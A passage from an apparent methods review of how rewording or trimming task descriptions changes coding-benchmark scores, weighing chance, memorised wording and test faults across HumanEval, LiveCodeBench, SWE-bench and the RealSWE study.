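OpenAI's harness looks up the original function name, so it would fail a correct `place_between`. In a copy of its code on Hugging Face, the harness joins the stored prompt, the model's completion and the tests into one program. If the stored prompt is the original, the program defines `intersperse` with only a docstring, so the function returns `None` and the tests fail. If the stored prompt is the edited one, `intersperse` doesn't exist and the program crashes.

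Akli and colleagues must have adapted this procedure, because OpenAI's instructions are to supply the completion without the prompt, whereas the team extracted whole blocks of code from the models' answers. They may have replaced the old function name in the tests or called whatever function the model wrote. Either method can fail on some items. If the tests use the new name, they will reject a correct program from a model that recognises the problem and uses the old name. If they call the first function in the file, they may call a helper function by mistake.

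The share of programs that ran without crashing gives some evidence of how many failures came from the lookup. For GPT-5-mini on HumanEval, this share fell from 97.6 to 91.5 percent under the vocabulary edit, the largest fall for any model and edit on that benchmark. That is a drop of 10 programs, while the model's score fell by 12 items. A missing function name would cause crashes like these, but so would other errors. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell by only one program, so nearly all of its extra failures were wrong answers, which could be real mistakes or calls to an empty function. The LiveCodeBench figures don't help, because the share that ran is always 0.1 points above the pass rate, which would mean that almost no program ran and gave a wrong answer. Running the tests again with both names for each function, which takes one extra line of code per program, would show how many failures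 came from the lookup.

Renaming also makes the comparison between the benchmarks less fair. If a program reads standard input and prints its answer, its functions can have any name, so renaming them cannot break the scoring. If all the LiveCodeBench items ran that way, renaming could break the scoring only on HumanEval. In that case, the fairer comparison for vocabulary is between the 3.9 points lost to the paraphrase on HumanEval and the 0.2 points lost on LiveCodeBench.

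MBPP seems to avoid this complication, because the example in the companion paper has no function name to change. The vocabulary edit lowered the ten models' average score there by 2.4 points from 45.6 percent, a relative fall of about 5 percent. The paraphrase alone caused almost the same relative fall on HumanEval. Constraint removal also had similar relative effects on the two benchmarks. It lowered the average by 7.9 points on MBPP (17 percent) and 11.8 on HumanEval (16 percent). MBPP's descriptions are even shorter than HumanEval's, so at least among sparse descriptions, a little extra detail did not visibly reduce the relative fall.

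## Chance and memorised wording as rival explanations

When Akli and colleagues made the vocabulary of LiveCodeBench's task descriptions vaguer, GPT-5-mini's score stayed the same, but 124 of its 1,055 results changed. The new wording may have caused those changes, but a model that solves an item only some of the time can also pass on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. A model that memorised an item during training may also score lower after a rewrite because the text no longer matches the memorised wording, even though the model can interpret the new version correctly.

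### Noise from the model and noise from the items

Wang separates two kinds of noise in a benchmark score. Prediction noise arises because a model can write different programs for the same description. Data noise arises because a benchmark is one particular set of items, and another set of the same kind would have been slightly easier or harder. If A is a model's result on an item, x the item and ε the randomness in one attempt, the total variance is

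Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

Var_x(E_ε[A]) is the data noise, or how much the model's chance of passing differs between items. E_x(Var_ε[A]) is the prediction noise, or how much results vary between attempts at the same item. All the variance is data noise if a model always passes half the items and always fails the rest, and all of it is prediction noise if the model has an even chance of passing each item.

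To compare two descriptions on N items, one needs the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error. With K attempts at each description it is

SE = √[(V_data + V_pred / K) / N]

where V_data and V_pred are the data and prediction variances of the difference between the two results on an item. More attempts reduce only the prediction noise. Pairing reduces the data noise, because an item that is hard with the original description is usually hard with the variant too, and subtracting one result from the other removes most of that shared difficulty.

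Wang works out what this means for HumanEval's 164 items, using two typical models that each solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest difference with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.)

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 | 11 |
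| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Eight points on HumanEval is 13 items. Vaguer vocabulary lowered the scores of eight of Akli and colleagues' ten models by less than that. But the eight-point threshold is for comparing two different models, so it is too strict here. One model's results on two versions of a description usually agree more often than two models' results do, so a smaller change can be convincing.

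If the claim is only that a rewrite lowered a score on HumanEval's 164 items, prediction noise is the only concern. Data noise also matters for a claim about rewording in general, because that claim covers items nobody tested. Adding models does little to reduce data noise, since ten models tested on HumanEval still share the same items and the same variants, including any faulty ones.

Averaging over enough attempts makes even a difference between true pass rates of 60 and 61 percent statistically significant, so a small p-value doesn't mean an effect is important.

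### Why greedy decoding doesn't remove the noise

Akli and colleagues used greedy decoding and state that repeating the experiment gives identical results. That would make the prediction noise zero for a fixed description, but a small change to the description could still lead the model to choose a different program.

Suppose that partway through a program, a model gives a probability of 0.51 to a line that handles an edge case correctly and 0.49 to one that doesn't. Greedy decoding picks the correct line every time. If an extra comma in the description reverses the probabilities, greedy decoding always picks the wrong line instead. The comma did cause the failure, in a sense, but any other trivial edit might have done the same, and the failure is no evidence of how well the model understood the description.

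Wang calls low temperatures and fixed random seeds brittle ways to reduce noise, because they work only for exactly the same model. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token.) On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise about the same, but data noise replaced prediction noise as the larger part. In a rewriting experiment, the noise hidden by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can reappear as flips. Akli and colleagues acknowledge that small individual flips may reflect this variance.

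Wang also found that when two models with a similar pass rate p each make one attempt, they tend to get different results on a share p(1 − p) of the items. At GPT-5-mini's pass rate of 52.5 percent, that is 25 percent. GPT-5-mini's own results changed on 12 percent of LiveCodeBench items after the vocabulary edit and on 16 percent after constraint removal. Swapping in a different model of the same strength would typically have changed more results, so the number of changes alone is poor evidence that an edit mattered.

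### Testing the balance of flips

McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean in one direction by more than chance would allow. It ignores items with the same result under both descriptions, since they don't favour either one. If the rewrite makes no difference on balance, each flip is like a coin toss. With n flips in total, s of them in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] / 2ⁿ

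When the flips split evenly, p is 1. For larger counts, a shortcut is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. A result above about 2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Wang describes the same calculation and calls it the sign test.

When Akli and colleagues removed a constraint from each HumanEval item, GPT-5-mini improved on 1 item and got worse on 17. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, these 18 results would be like 18 coin tosses, which have 262,144 possible sequences. Only 19 of those sequences contain at most one head. Doubling that number to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 2 × 19 / 262,144, or about 0.0001. The table applies the same test to this and four other results from the study.

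| Benchmark and edit | Model | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, constraint removed | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 17 | 0.0001 |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | GPT-5-mini | 65 | 105 | 0.003 |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | Code Llama 34B | 10 | 30 | 0.002 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer vocabulary | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52 | 35 | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer vocabulary | GPT-5-mini | 62 | 62 | 1 |

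On HumanEval, the losses from constraint removal are hard to attribute to chance, since all ten models have p-values of 0.02 or less. On LiveCodeBench, only GPT-5-mini and Code Llama 34B have p-values below 0.05 for that edit, and no model does for vaguer vocabulary. GPT-5-mini's loss of 40 items is still strong evidence that removing a constraint can lower a model's pass rate even on a detailed benchmark.

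Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's net gain of 17 items is the largest improvement by any model on LiveCodeBench under either edit. Its p-value of 0.09 overstates the evidence for a real effect, because it is the best of twenty results (ten models and two edits). If none of the twenty reflected a real effect, chance alone would still produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average.

The p-value also depends on how many items got worse and how many improved. A net loss of 12 HumanEval items has a p-value of 0.0005 if 12 items got worse and none improved, but 0.04 if 20 got worse and 8 improved.

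McNemar's test can't show whether any particular flip was due to chance. GPT-5-mini's 62 improvements and 62 losses could all be noise, but the counts would be the same if the new vocabulary had helped on 62 items and hurt on 62 others.

### Improvements shared by several models

Akli and colleagues address this problem mainly by looking for improvements that recur across models. Under vaguer vocabulary, 69 LiveCodeBench items went from fail to pass for at least two models, which they argue indicates that something in the original text was misleading. But ten models produced 411 improvements on 1,055 items, so some items would improve for more than one model by chance.

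The paper has no chance baseline, so the expected numbers below were calculated from its flip counts. They assume that each model's improvements fall on items at random, with every item equally likely.

| Edit | Models that improved on the item | Items observed | Items expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer vocabulary | Two or more | 69 | 58 |
| Vaguer vocabulary | Three or more | 15 | 6 |
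| Constraint removed | Two or more | 27 | 31 |
| Constraint removed | Three or more | 3 | 2 |

Constraint removal shows no sign of consistency beyond chance. For vocabulary, 69 is not far above the 58 expected by chance, a number that would typically vary by about 7 in either direction. The 15 items on which three or more models improved are harder to attribute to chance.

Assuming that every item has an equal chance of improving, however, underestimates how often several models would improve on the same item by chance. A model can't improve on an item it already passes, and it is unlikely to start passing one that is far too hard for it, so improvements are concentrated on borderline items. If only half the items were borderline enough to flip, chance would produce about 95 items with two or more improvements and 19 with three or more, both above the observed numbers. Some of the 15 items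 may still contain a misleading word, but the overlap between models doesn't establish that.

The typing errors allow a more direct comparison because they act roughly as a placebo. The inferred counts for this formatting noise on LiveCodeBench are roughly 296 improvements and 338 losses. Relative to that baseline, removing constraints added about 49 losses and no improvements, while vaguer vocabulary added about 115 improvements and 92 losses.

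That is hard to reconcile with the team's analysis of causes. They attributed only 7 of the 106 improvements they examined to chance or to no identifiable cause. Yet typing errors, which contain no helpful information, seem to have produced about 30 improvements per model on average.

Further runs could settle the question. One would test a purer placebo, such as an extra blank line in every description, and count how many results flip under greedy decoding. Another would have every model write ten new programs from the original description and ten from the variant for each of the 69 items, at a temperature above zero. If the improvements are real, the variant's pass rate should stay higher on those items. This second test would take 13,800 programs, only about a third more than the team needed to run one edit through LiveCodeBench.

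### Choosing items by their results

The new runs are necessary because the team chose the 69 items for having improved. Anything chosen for an extreme result tends to have a less extreme one the next time, because the luck that contributed to the first result doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Chance especially affects experiments on failed items. Midolo and colleagues, for instance, required ten failures in ten runs before rewriting a description, but only one pass in ten runs afterwards. An item with a true pass rate of 5 percent has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. It then has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in the next ten runs, even with the same description. The number of their 690 successes that arose this way depends on how many such items there were.

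The same problem arises in reverse when researchers start from items that a model passed. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, tested GPT-4o on 1,191 LeetCode questions, and it solved 63 percent. They then had GPT-4o replace one, two or three keywords with synonyms in each of the 750 questions it had solved. In a question about how many ways people can wear different hats, "hats" became "headwear", "people" became "individuals" and "ways" became "methods". Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 93 percent with one word replaced, and to about 91 percent with two or three. They concluded that GPT-4o's success came from memory, not reasoning.

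The original pass rate is 100 percent because the team kept only questions GPT-4o had passed, and they don't report running those questions a second time. If GPT-4o reliably solves 650 of the questions and has an even chance on each of 200 others, it would pass about 750 on a first run. On a second run of those 750 with the same wording, it would pass the 650 reliable ones and about half of the 100 it had passed by chance. That is about 700, or 93 percent, the same rate the team found after replacing one word.

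Testing only the items a model solved with the original descriptions can be misleading. In Akli and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini solved 554 LiveCodeBench items with the original descriptions and failed 62 of them when the vocabulary was vaguer. A test of only those 554 items would have shown a fall from 100 to 89 percent, although the score across all items didn't change.

The comparison between different numbers of synonyms is sounder, because all three conditions use the same 750 questions. GPT-4o solved 694 with one word replaced, 682 with two and 680 with three. This suggests that further rewording slightly lowers the pass rate, but McNemar's test can't be run without knowing which questions changed between solved and unsolved.

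Jo and colleagues' other evidence for memorisation is that, among LeetCode questions labelled medium or hard, GPT-4o did worse on the newer ones, which are less likely to have been in its training data. LeetCode numbers its questions in the order it adds them, so their relative age is known. The newer questions could also be harder, since people assign the difficulty labels by hand and standards can drift.

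The result from each half of the study can therefore be explained another way. Analysing question age and synonyms together could have made a much better test, because if GPT-4o relied on memorised wording, synonyms should lower its pass rate more on old questions than on new ones. The team analysed the two separately and did not report the combination.

### What memorised wording can do to a score

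According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. In its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it checked several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of the headline scores.

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, deliberately contaminated small models by fine-tuning them on leaked benchmark items, then tested them on the original items and on rewritten versions. Their system gives each problem a new setting but keeps the algorithm the same. For example, a task about splitting a string into words becomes one about a recommendation system developer who has to break up a user's post. In the pass@3 scores for the rewritten problems, each program comes from a different rewrite.

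| Model | Leaked items in training | Originals, pass@3 (%) | Rewrites, pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 82 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 35 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 88 | 24 |

When trained on the leaked items, the smaller model scores 69 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals. Nearly all of this gap comes from an inflated score on the originals, because the same model trained without the leaked items scores only 5 points lower on the rewrites. A researcher who didn't know about the leak might conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to wording.

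Fine-tuning on test items exposes a model to them much more than a few copies scattered through a huge training set would, so this experiment shows what memorisation can do but not how common it is. Flaws in the rewrites may explain the clean models' small losses. The team found that about 95 percent of the rewrites it checked were consistent with the originals, but that some contained so much extra information that they could confuse a reader.

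HumanEval is an obvious candidate for this effect because, according to an estimate cited by Akli and colleagues, between 8 and 18 percent of it overlaps directly with training datasets. Their models solved 12 fewer items on average when the vocabulary was vaguer. The top of the estimated range is about 30 items, so failure to recall memorised solutions could in principle account for the entire loss. DyCodeEval also singles out one of those ten models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as possibly contaminated. It was the only ordinary model tested in that paper whose scores were consistently out of line with the rest on both HumanEval and MBPP when originals were compared with rewrites.

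Memorisation can also make an edit's effect look too small. If the edit deletes a requirement, a model that remembers the item can supply the requirement from memory and still pass. Akli and colleagues suggest for this reason that their measured drops on HumanEval may be a lower bound. With paraphrases, memorisation instead makes the effect look too large.

A pass can be a sign of memorisation. In Yang and colleagues' digit-product variant, for instance, the description no longer says to multiply only the odd digits, but the tests still require it. A model that multiplies only the odd digits has probably seen the original problem.

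### Comparing old and new problems

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, tested the combination missing from the LeetCode study. They needed fresh problems for a benchmark of code search, so they had an OpenAI model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems with new names, settings and synonyms. Human reviewers checked that the meaning stayed the same. Two models then wrote one program per problem in each of five programming languages, from both the original and the rewritten text. The problems come in an older set of 167, from September 2024 to January 2025, and a newer set of 175, from January to April 2025.

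| Model | Problems | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Older | 34.7 | 22.4 | −12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer | 28.5 | 30.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Older | 42.6 | 34.0 | −8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Newer | 37.6 | 31.1 | −6.5 |

The useful quantity here is the difference between the two changes:

D = (change on older problems) − (change on newer problems)

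Any general difficulty with rewritten text should affect both sets equally and so cancel out in D. Memorised wording should affect mainly the older set and make D negative. D is −14.0 percentage points for Claude and −2.1 for Gemini.

Claude's result looks like memorisation, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Five programs for one problem are not independent results, but even if each problem counted only once, Wang's rule of thumb would give D a standard error of about 5 points.

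Memorisation explains Gemini's result less well. Both models have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, yet Gemini's pass rate fell nearly as much on the newer problems as on the older ones. Xue and colleagues suggest that its training data ran up to the cutoff. Even then, the data could cover only the first few weeks of the newer set, which continues into April. The rewritten problems may simply be harder for Gemini, whatever their age.

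The dates are less clear for Claude, too. Anthropic considers Claude's knowledge reliable only up to January 2025, but the training data runs to July 2025, so Claude could have seen the newer problems as well. Those problems would have had less time to spread across the web by then, which might be enough to explain the contrast. Besides the description, the rewriting also changed names in the starter code and made small edits to tests that contained words, although the team confirmed that solutions to the original problems still passed.

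### Memory that survives a rewrite

A model can still recall a memorised item after its task description is rewritten. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested directly for memorisation of SWE-bench Verified. They gave models an item's identifier and small pieces of the GitHub issue, but no access to the code. Every model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65 percent of the items, for instance by naming the files that needed changing. Every model also recalled details of the actual patch or tests on more than 18 percent of the items.

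They then rewrote the issues, and in a separate condition renamed the files, classes and functions throughout each repository while leaving its behaviour the same. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Model | Original | Issue rewritten | Repository names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |

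Rewriting the issue barely changed the models' scores, even though they had evidently memorised many of the items. A stable score under paraphrase therefore does not prove that the score is free of contamination. Models probably recognise a repository task more from the names in the code than from the wording of the issue.

However, renaming makes it harder to use general knowledge of a project, as well as memories of the benchmark. Many of the items come from well-known projects such as Django, a Python framework for building websites. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed all its classes, and that programmer's knowledge isn't contamination.

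To check whether the changes simply make tasks harder, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 items created after its release. It passed 17.3 percent both with the original repositories and with all the changes together. On SWE-bench Verified, the same combination had cut its score from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, a relative fall of about a quarter. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but a fall of a quarter from 17.3 percent would be only four or five items out of 110, and chance could hide a difference that small.

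### Telling the explanations apart

Chance, memorised wording and poor comprehension each predict something different once an experiment has repeated runs and items of different ages:

| If the cause is | Repeated runs on the same items | Items newer than the training data | A paraphrase that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The flips mostly don't recur | No different from older items | Causes about as many flips as a placebo |
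| Memorised wording | The losses recur | Little or no loss | Causes a loss on older items |
| Poor comprehension of the new text | The losses recur | A similar loss | Causes a loss if it is harder to follow |

Omitting a requirement from the description would also cause losses that recur on items of any age, but a careful paraphrase would cause none.

The failing programs hold further evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, reversed the usual design. They changed one piece of logic in a reference solution and wrote a new description and tests to match, while keeping the task superficially similar. A model that recites the old solution now fails, and its program gives it away. They score this behaviour with an index:

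HMI = similarity to the old solution × relative fall in pass rate

On MBPP tasks, the index dropped from 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to zero for the largest. On BigCodeBench, where the tasks are harder, even the largest model still had a substantial score. The team cautions that a high score doesn't prove an item was in the training data, since a model can also produce a familiar solution because it overlooked the change. The same check would work for ordinary rewrites. If a model fails a task with a changed requirement but its program closely matches the original reference solution, it probably overlooked the change.

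*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes another sign of memorisation. A model that has memorised a solution should repeat it in separate sessions, while one that works the problem out should vary more. This test can't be used with greedy decoding, and it is also a problem for very easy items, which may have only one natural solution.

Akli and colleagues may already have some of this evidence, because LiveCodeBench problems are dated and they could split their flips by problem age without rerunning any models. One of their results already counts against memorisation as a complete explanation. Code Llama 34B dates from 2023 and most of the LiveCodeBench problems are newer, so it can't have memorised their wording. Yet it lost 30 of its 143 passes and gained only 10 when a constraint was removed.

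## Repository tasks rewritten field by field: RealSWE

Most of the tasks so far ask for a single function or a short program. Professional programmers more often change existing software, working from someone else's description of what is wrong. Two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, imitate that work using real software projects. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) splits their task descriptions into kinds of information, such as the steps that trigger a bug, and measures how much each kind contributes to the pass rate.

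### Issues, hidden tests and reference patches

Each SWE-bench item comes from a GitHub issue that developers have already resolved. The issue's text is the task description. The model also gets the project's full code repository as it was before the fix. It works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps before it submits a patch. The reference solution is the developers' own patch.

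The tests come from the same set of changes as that patch, and the agent never sees them. The agent's patch has to pass all of them. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else in the project.

The developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, so other correct fixes can fail them. Engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench items to build SWE-bench Verified and kept 500, but many faults remained. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of 138 items that the model o3 did not solve reliably had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one of these faulty items, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue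 never mentions, so a working patch fails unless it uses that name.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds information to the task descriptions to try to prevent such failures. The benchmark has 731 public items, and each description contains a problem statement and a list called Requirements. Some also have an Interface, which gives the names and signatures of functions that the tests call. The team consulted the tests when writing the Requirements. For example, if a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement states that message. One item adds Google Books as a source for a library catalogue, and its Requirements include logging a warning and skipping the book if a search returns more than one result.

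When Deng and colleagues gave agents only the problem statement, without the additions, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of the valid solutions. Even with the additions, about 30 percent of the public items are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

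### What real requests contain

Kim and colleagues compared 1,229 descriptions from the two benchmarks with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The requests come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected sessions from public repositories with the developers' consent. GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each description or request into fields. The table gives the percentage that contained each field.

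| Type of task | Field | Real requests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem, including any error messages | 99.8 | 100 |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Bug fix | Reproduction steps | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Bug fix | Environment, such as software versions | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Bug fix | Additional information, such as links | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| Feature request | The requested feature | 99.7 | 100 |
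| Feature request | Motivation | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| Feature request | Additional information | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Of the real requests, 88 percent gave only the problem or requested feature, with or without additional information, compared with 7 percent of the benchmark descriptions. Most requests were also casual in style (87 percent), while most benchmark descriptions were formal (94 percent).

The real requests are sparse but not always short. They average 1,427 characters, probably because some users paste in long error messages. Agents also often receive a much fuller description than these requests suggest, because they work from a detailed plan. Before filtering, Kim and colleagues had 1,589 opening messages that asked an agent to write or debug code, and a third of them (523) were plans drafted by the coding agent Claude Code and recorded as user messages. The team removed these because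 it wanted to know how people write.

The team also kept only the first message of each session, so it missed information that users added later. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns. The developers in their data were early adopters willing to publish their sessions, and about 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. The 88 percent therefore describes only the opening messages of one group of developers.

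### One issue, many variants

To make the variants, GPT-5.4 first labelled each item a bug fix or a feature request. It removed headings and other text left over from GitHub's issue templates, then assigned every remaining line to a field without changing the words. Finally, it rewrote each field in the casual, imperative, confident style most common among real users, which avoids the first person. It left code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

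The fields can then be combined freely, so one variant of a bug report might contain only the problem, and another the problem and the desired behaviour. Each set of variants forms a task family with the same repository, reference patch and tests. Only items with text in every field qualified, which left 403 candidates. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked the sorting and rewriting and rejected 22, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

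The sorting was mostly accurate. People checked 372 fields from 100 items and found 25 fields with some text that belonged elsewhere.

### Three runs and a majority vote

Each model attempted every version three times, using the same simple agent program and at most 100 steps per attempt. The reported pass rates are averages over the three runs, but for the significance tests, an item counted as solved only if the model passed it at least twice.

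To compare two versions for one model, the team applied the exact McNemar test to the flips. They adjusted the p-values for the number of models with the Holm correction. With four models, the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on.

Items from the same repository may also succeed or fail together, and treating them as independent would make the results look too certain. The team therefore calculated its 95 percent intervals by randomly drawing whole repositories, with replacement, 10,000 times and recomputing the effect each time. An effect that comes mostly from one repository gets a wide interval because some draws leave it out.

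The majority rule can magnify a change. If a model passes an item in one of three runs with one description and in two of three with another, its average on that item rises from 1/3 to 2/3, but the majority result goes from 0 to 1. The averages are therefore a better measure of the size of an effect.

### The effect of realistic requests

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues picked one variant per family. Some variants gave only the problem or requested feature and others added more information, in roughly the proportions found among real requests. All seven models did worse than with the original descriptions, by 6.4 points on average. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 53.9 to 45.9 percent. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Six of the models also cost more to run with the shorter requests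 because they worked for longer.

The paper stresses that the models' ranking changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 ahead, a relative shift of 1.5 points. Under the majority rule the shift was 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.3 and a p-value of 0.04. The team singled out this pair from the 21 possible among seven models without correcting for the others, so this is weak evidence that realistic requests favour MiMo.

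### Removing one field at a time

The team then took four of the models through a series of versions, each with one field less than the one before. These are the results for bug fixes, averaged over the four models:

| Version | Pass rate (%) | Change from previous version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 56.3 | |
| All five fields, rewritten in a casual style | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Additional information removed | 54.5 | −1.8 |
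| Environment also removed | 55.1 | +0.7 |
| Reproduction steps also removed | 54.4 | −0.7 |
| Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4 | −8.0 |

The pass rate fell by about 10 points between the first and last versions, but comparing only those two can't show whether the casual style or any of the missing fields caused the fall. The versions in between show that 8 of those points were lost when the desired behaviour was removed, a significant loss for each of the four models (corrected p < 0.01). Removing the environment or the reproduction steps did not significantly lower any model's pass rate.

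The version in the second row is a necessary control for deletion experiments because it has the same writer and style as the later versions but keeps all the information. None of the eight style comparisons (four models on two types of task) was significant. But on feature requests, the casual version scored 1.8 points lower on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so style may still have a moderate effect on some models.

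For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the pass rate by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, and the other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8. Kim and colleagues treat the average effect as real because its interval, from 0.2 to 8.2, excludes zero, but their test gives a p-value of 0.076. The evidence that motivation matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence that desired behaviour does.

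Removing the environment details significantly improved MiMo V2.5 in the corrected tests, by 6.2 points under the majority rule and 3.3 in the plain averages. No other model improved significantly, and it is hard to see why a list of software versions would harm only one model so much.

### Does the order of removal matter?

In this series, the reproduction steps are removed while the description still includes the desired behaviour. The steps might look useless only because the rest of the description already gives the agent the information it needs. To check this, RealSWE tested the two DeepSeek models on more combinations of fields. Adding the desired behaviour raised their pass rates by 6.4 to 10.4 percentage points whatever other fields were present, although three of the ten comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance.

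These results also imply that adding reproduction steps to a bare problem changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate by −0.2 points and V4 Flash's by +2.3. So the steps don't make up for leaving out the desired behaviour.

RealSWE removes the same field from every item, and each field, though still broad, has a stated definition. This gives considerably stronger grounds for attributing a change in pass rate to a particular field than most of the earlier experiments did. *Saving SWE-Bench*, a previous attempt to turn benchmark issues into realistic requests, changes several properties of the text at once, as Kim and colleagues point out. In Akli and colleagues' constraint removals, the deleted sentence might be the core of the task in one item and an unimportant numerical limit in another.

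### What the selected items can show

The bug reports are unusual because every field must contain text. By the paper's counts, only about one in eight of the benchmarks' bug reports originally had all five fields. Another 101 lacked only the environment, so the team copied those details from the container in which the agent runs and added them to the original descriptions too.

These 101 made up about half of the bug-fix candidates. Removing their environment field could hardly have mattered, because the agent could find the same versions by running a command. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where a user's bug appears only on a different operating system.

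The selection doesn't seem to have favoured easy items. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9 percent of the selected items and 63.0 percent of the rest, and the selected items had longer reference patches, averaging 134 lines against 94. But the 8-point loss applies to complete reports with the statement of desired behaviour removed, and may be too high for reports that people wrote without one. Reporters who state the desired behaviour separately may leave it out of their description of the problem, while a description written without that separate statement may already imply what should happen.

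### Desired behaviour and fair tests

Kim and colleagues advise users to state the desired behaviour when they ask for a bug fix. This is sensible whether the drop in pass rate comes from the agent or from the tests, but the cause matters when interpreting a benchmark score, as it did for Larbi and colleagues' incomplete descriptions. The agent may have missed behaviour it could have worked out from the code, or it may have written an admissible patch that the tests reject.

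The paper's example requests illustrate both possibilities. One asks for a fix to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, because a selection tool forces the axes to include zero. The desired behaviour is obvious from the request. Another asks for a fix to Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, because it reports a duplicate glossary term when two entries differ only in capitalisation. It is unclear from the request whether a patch should treat the two spellings as different terms, or treat them as one term and stop reporting the error.

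Unfair tests are a serious possibility in the rewritten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, because Kim and colleagues merged the Requirements into the description before GPT-5.4 sorted the lines. For a bug fix, the desired-behaviour field covers what "should have happened instead of the bug", which is where many of the Requirements would naturally go. Deleting that field would also remove the text that Deng and colleagues had added to make the tests fair. Agents still had the function names listed in the Interface, which stayed available in every version, but it wouldn't include details such as the need to log a warning or which error message to use.

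In a feature request, most of the Requirements would instead count as part of the requested feature, which stays in every version. That may be one reason realistic wording lowers the pass rate on feature requests by only 3.7 points. Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a description of a new feature already contains the desired behaviour. They don't report how many Requirements went into each field, or separate results for the two benchmarks.

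An experiment on SWE-bench Verified alone, which has no such Requirements, gives some indication. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labelled the contents of the benchmark's bug reports by hand and chose 65 that contained every main kind of information. They removed one kind at a time and ran three models three times on each version. The table gives the odds of a pass (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) relative to the full report.

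| Information removed | Relative odds of passing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour and reproduction steps | 0.82 | 0.56–1.21 |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 | 0.45–0.95 |
| Suggested fixes and the bug's location | 0.42 | 0.29–0.61 |
| All of the above | 0.38 | 0.27–0.56 |

Removing the expected behaviour along with the reproduction steps had no significant effect. Removing the expected behaviour also made little difference once the bug's location and the suggested fixes, which might otherwise have revealed what the program should do, were gone. The odds only moved from 0.42 to 0.38.

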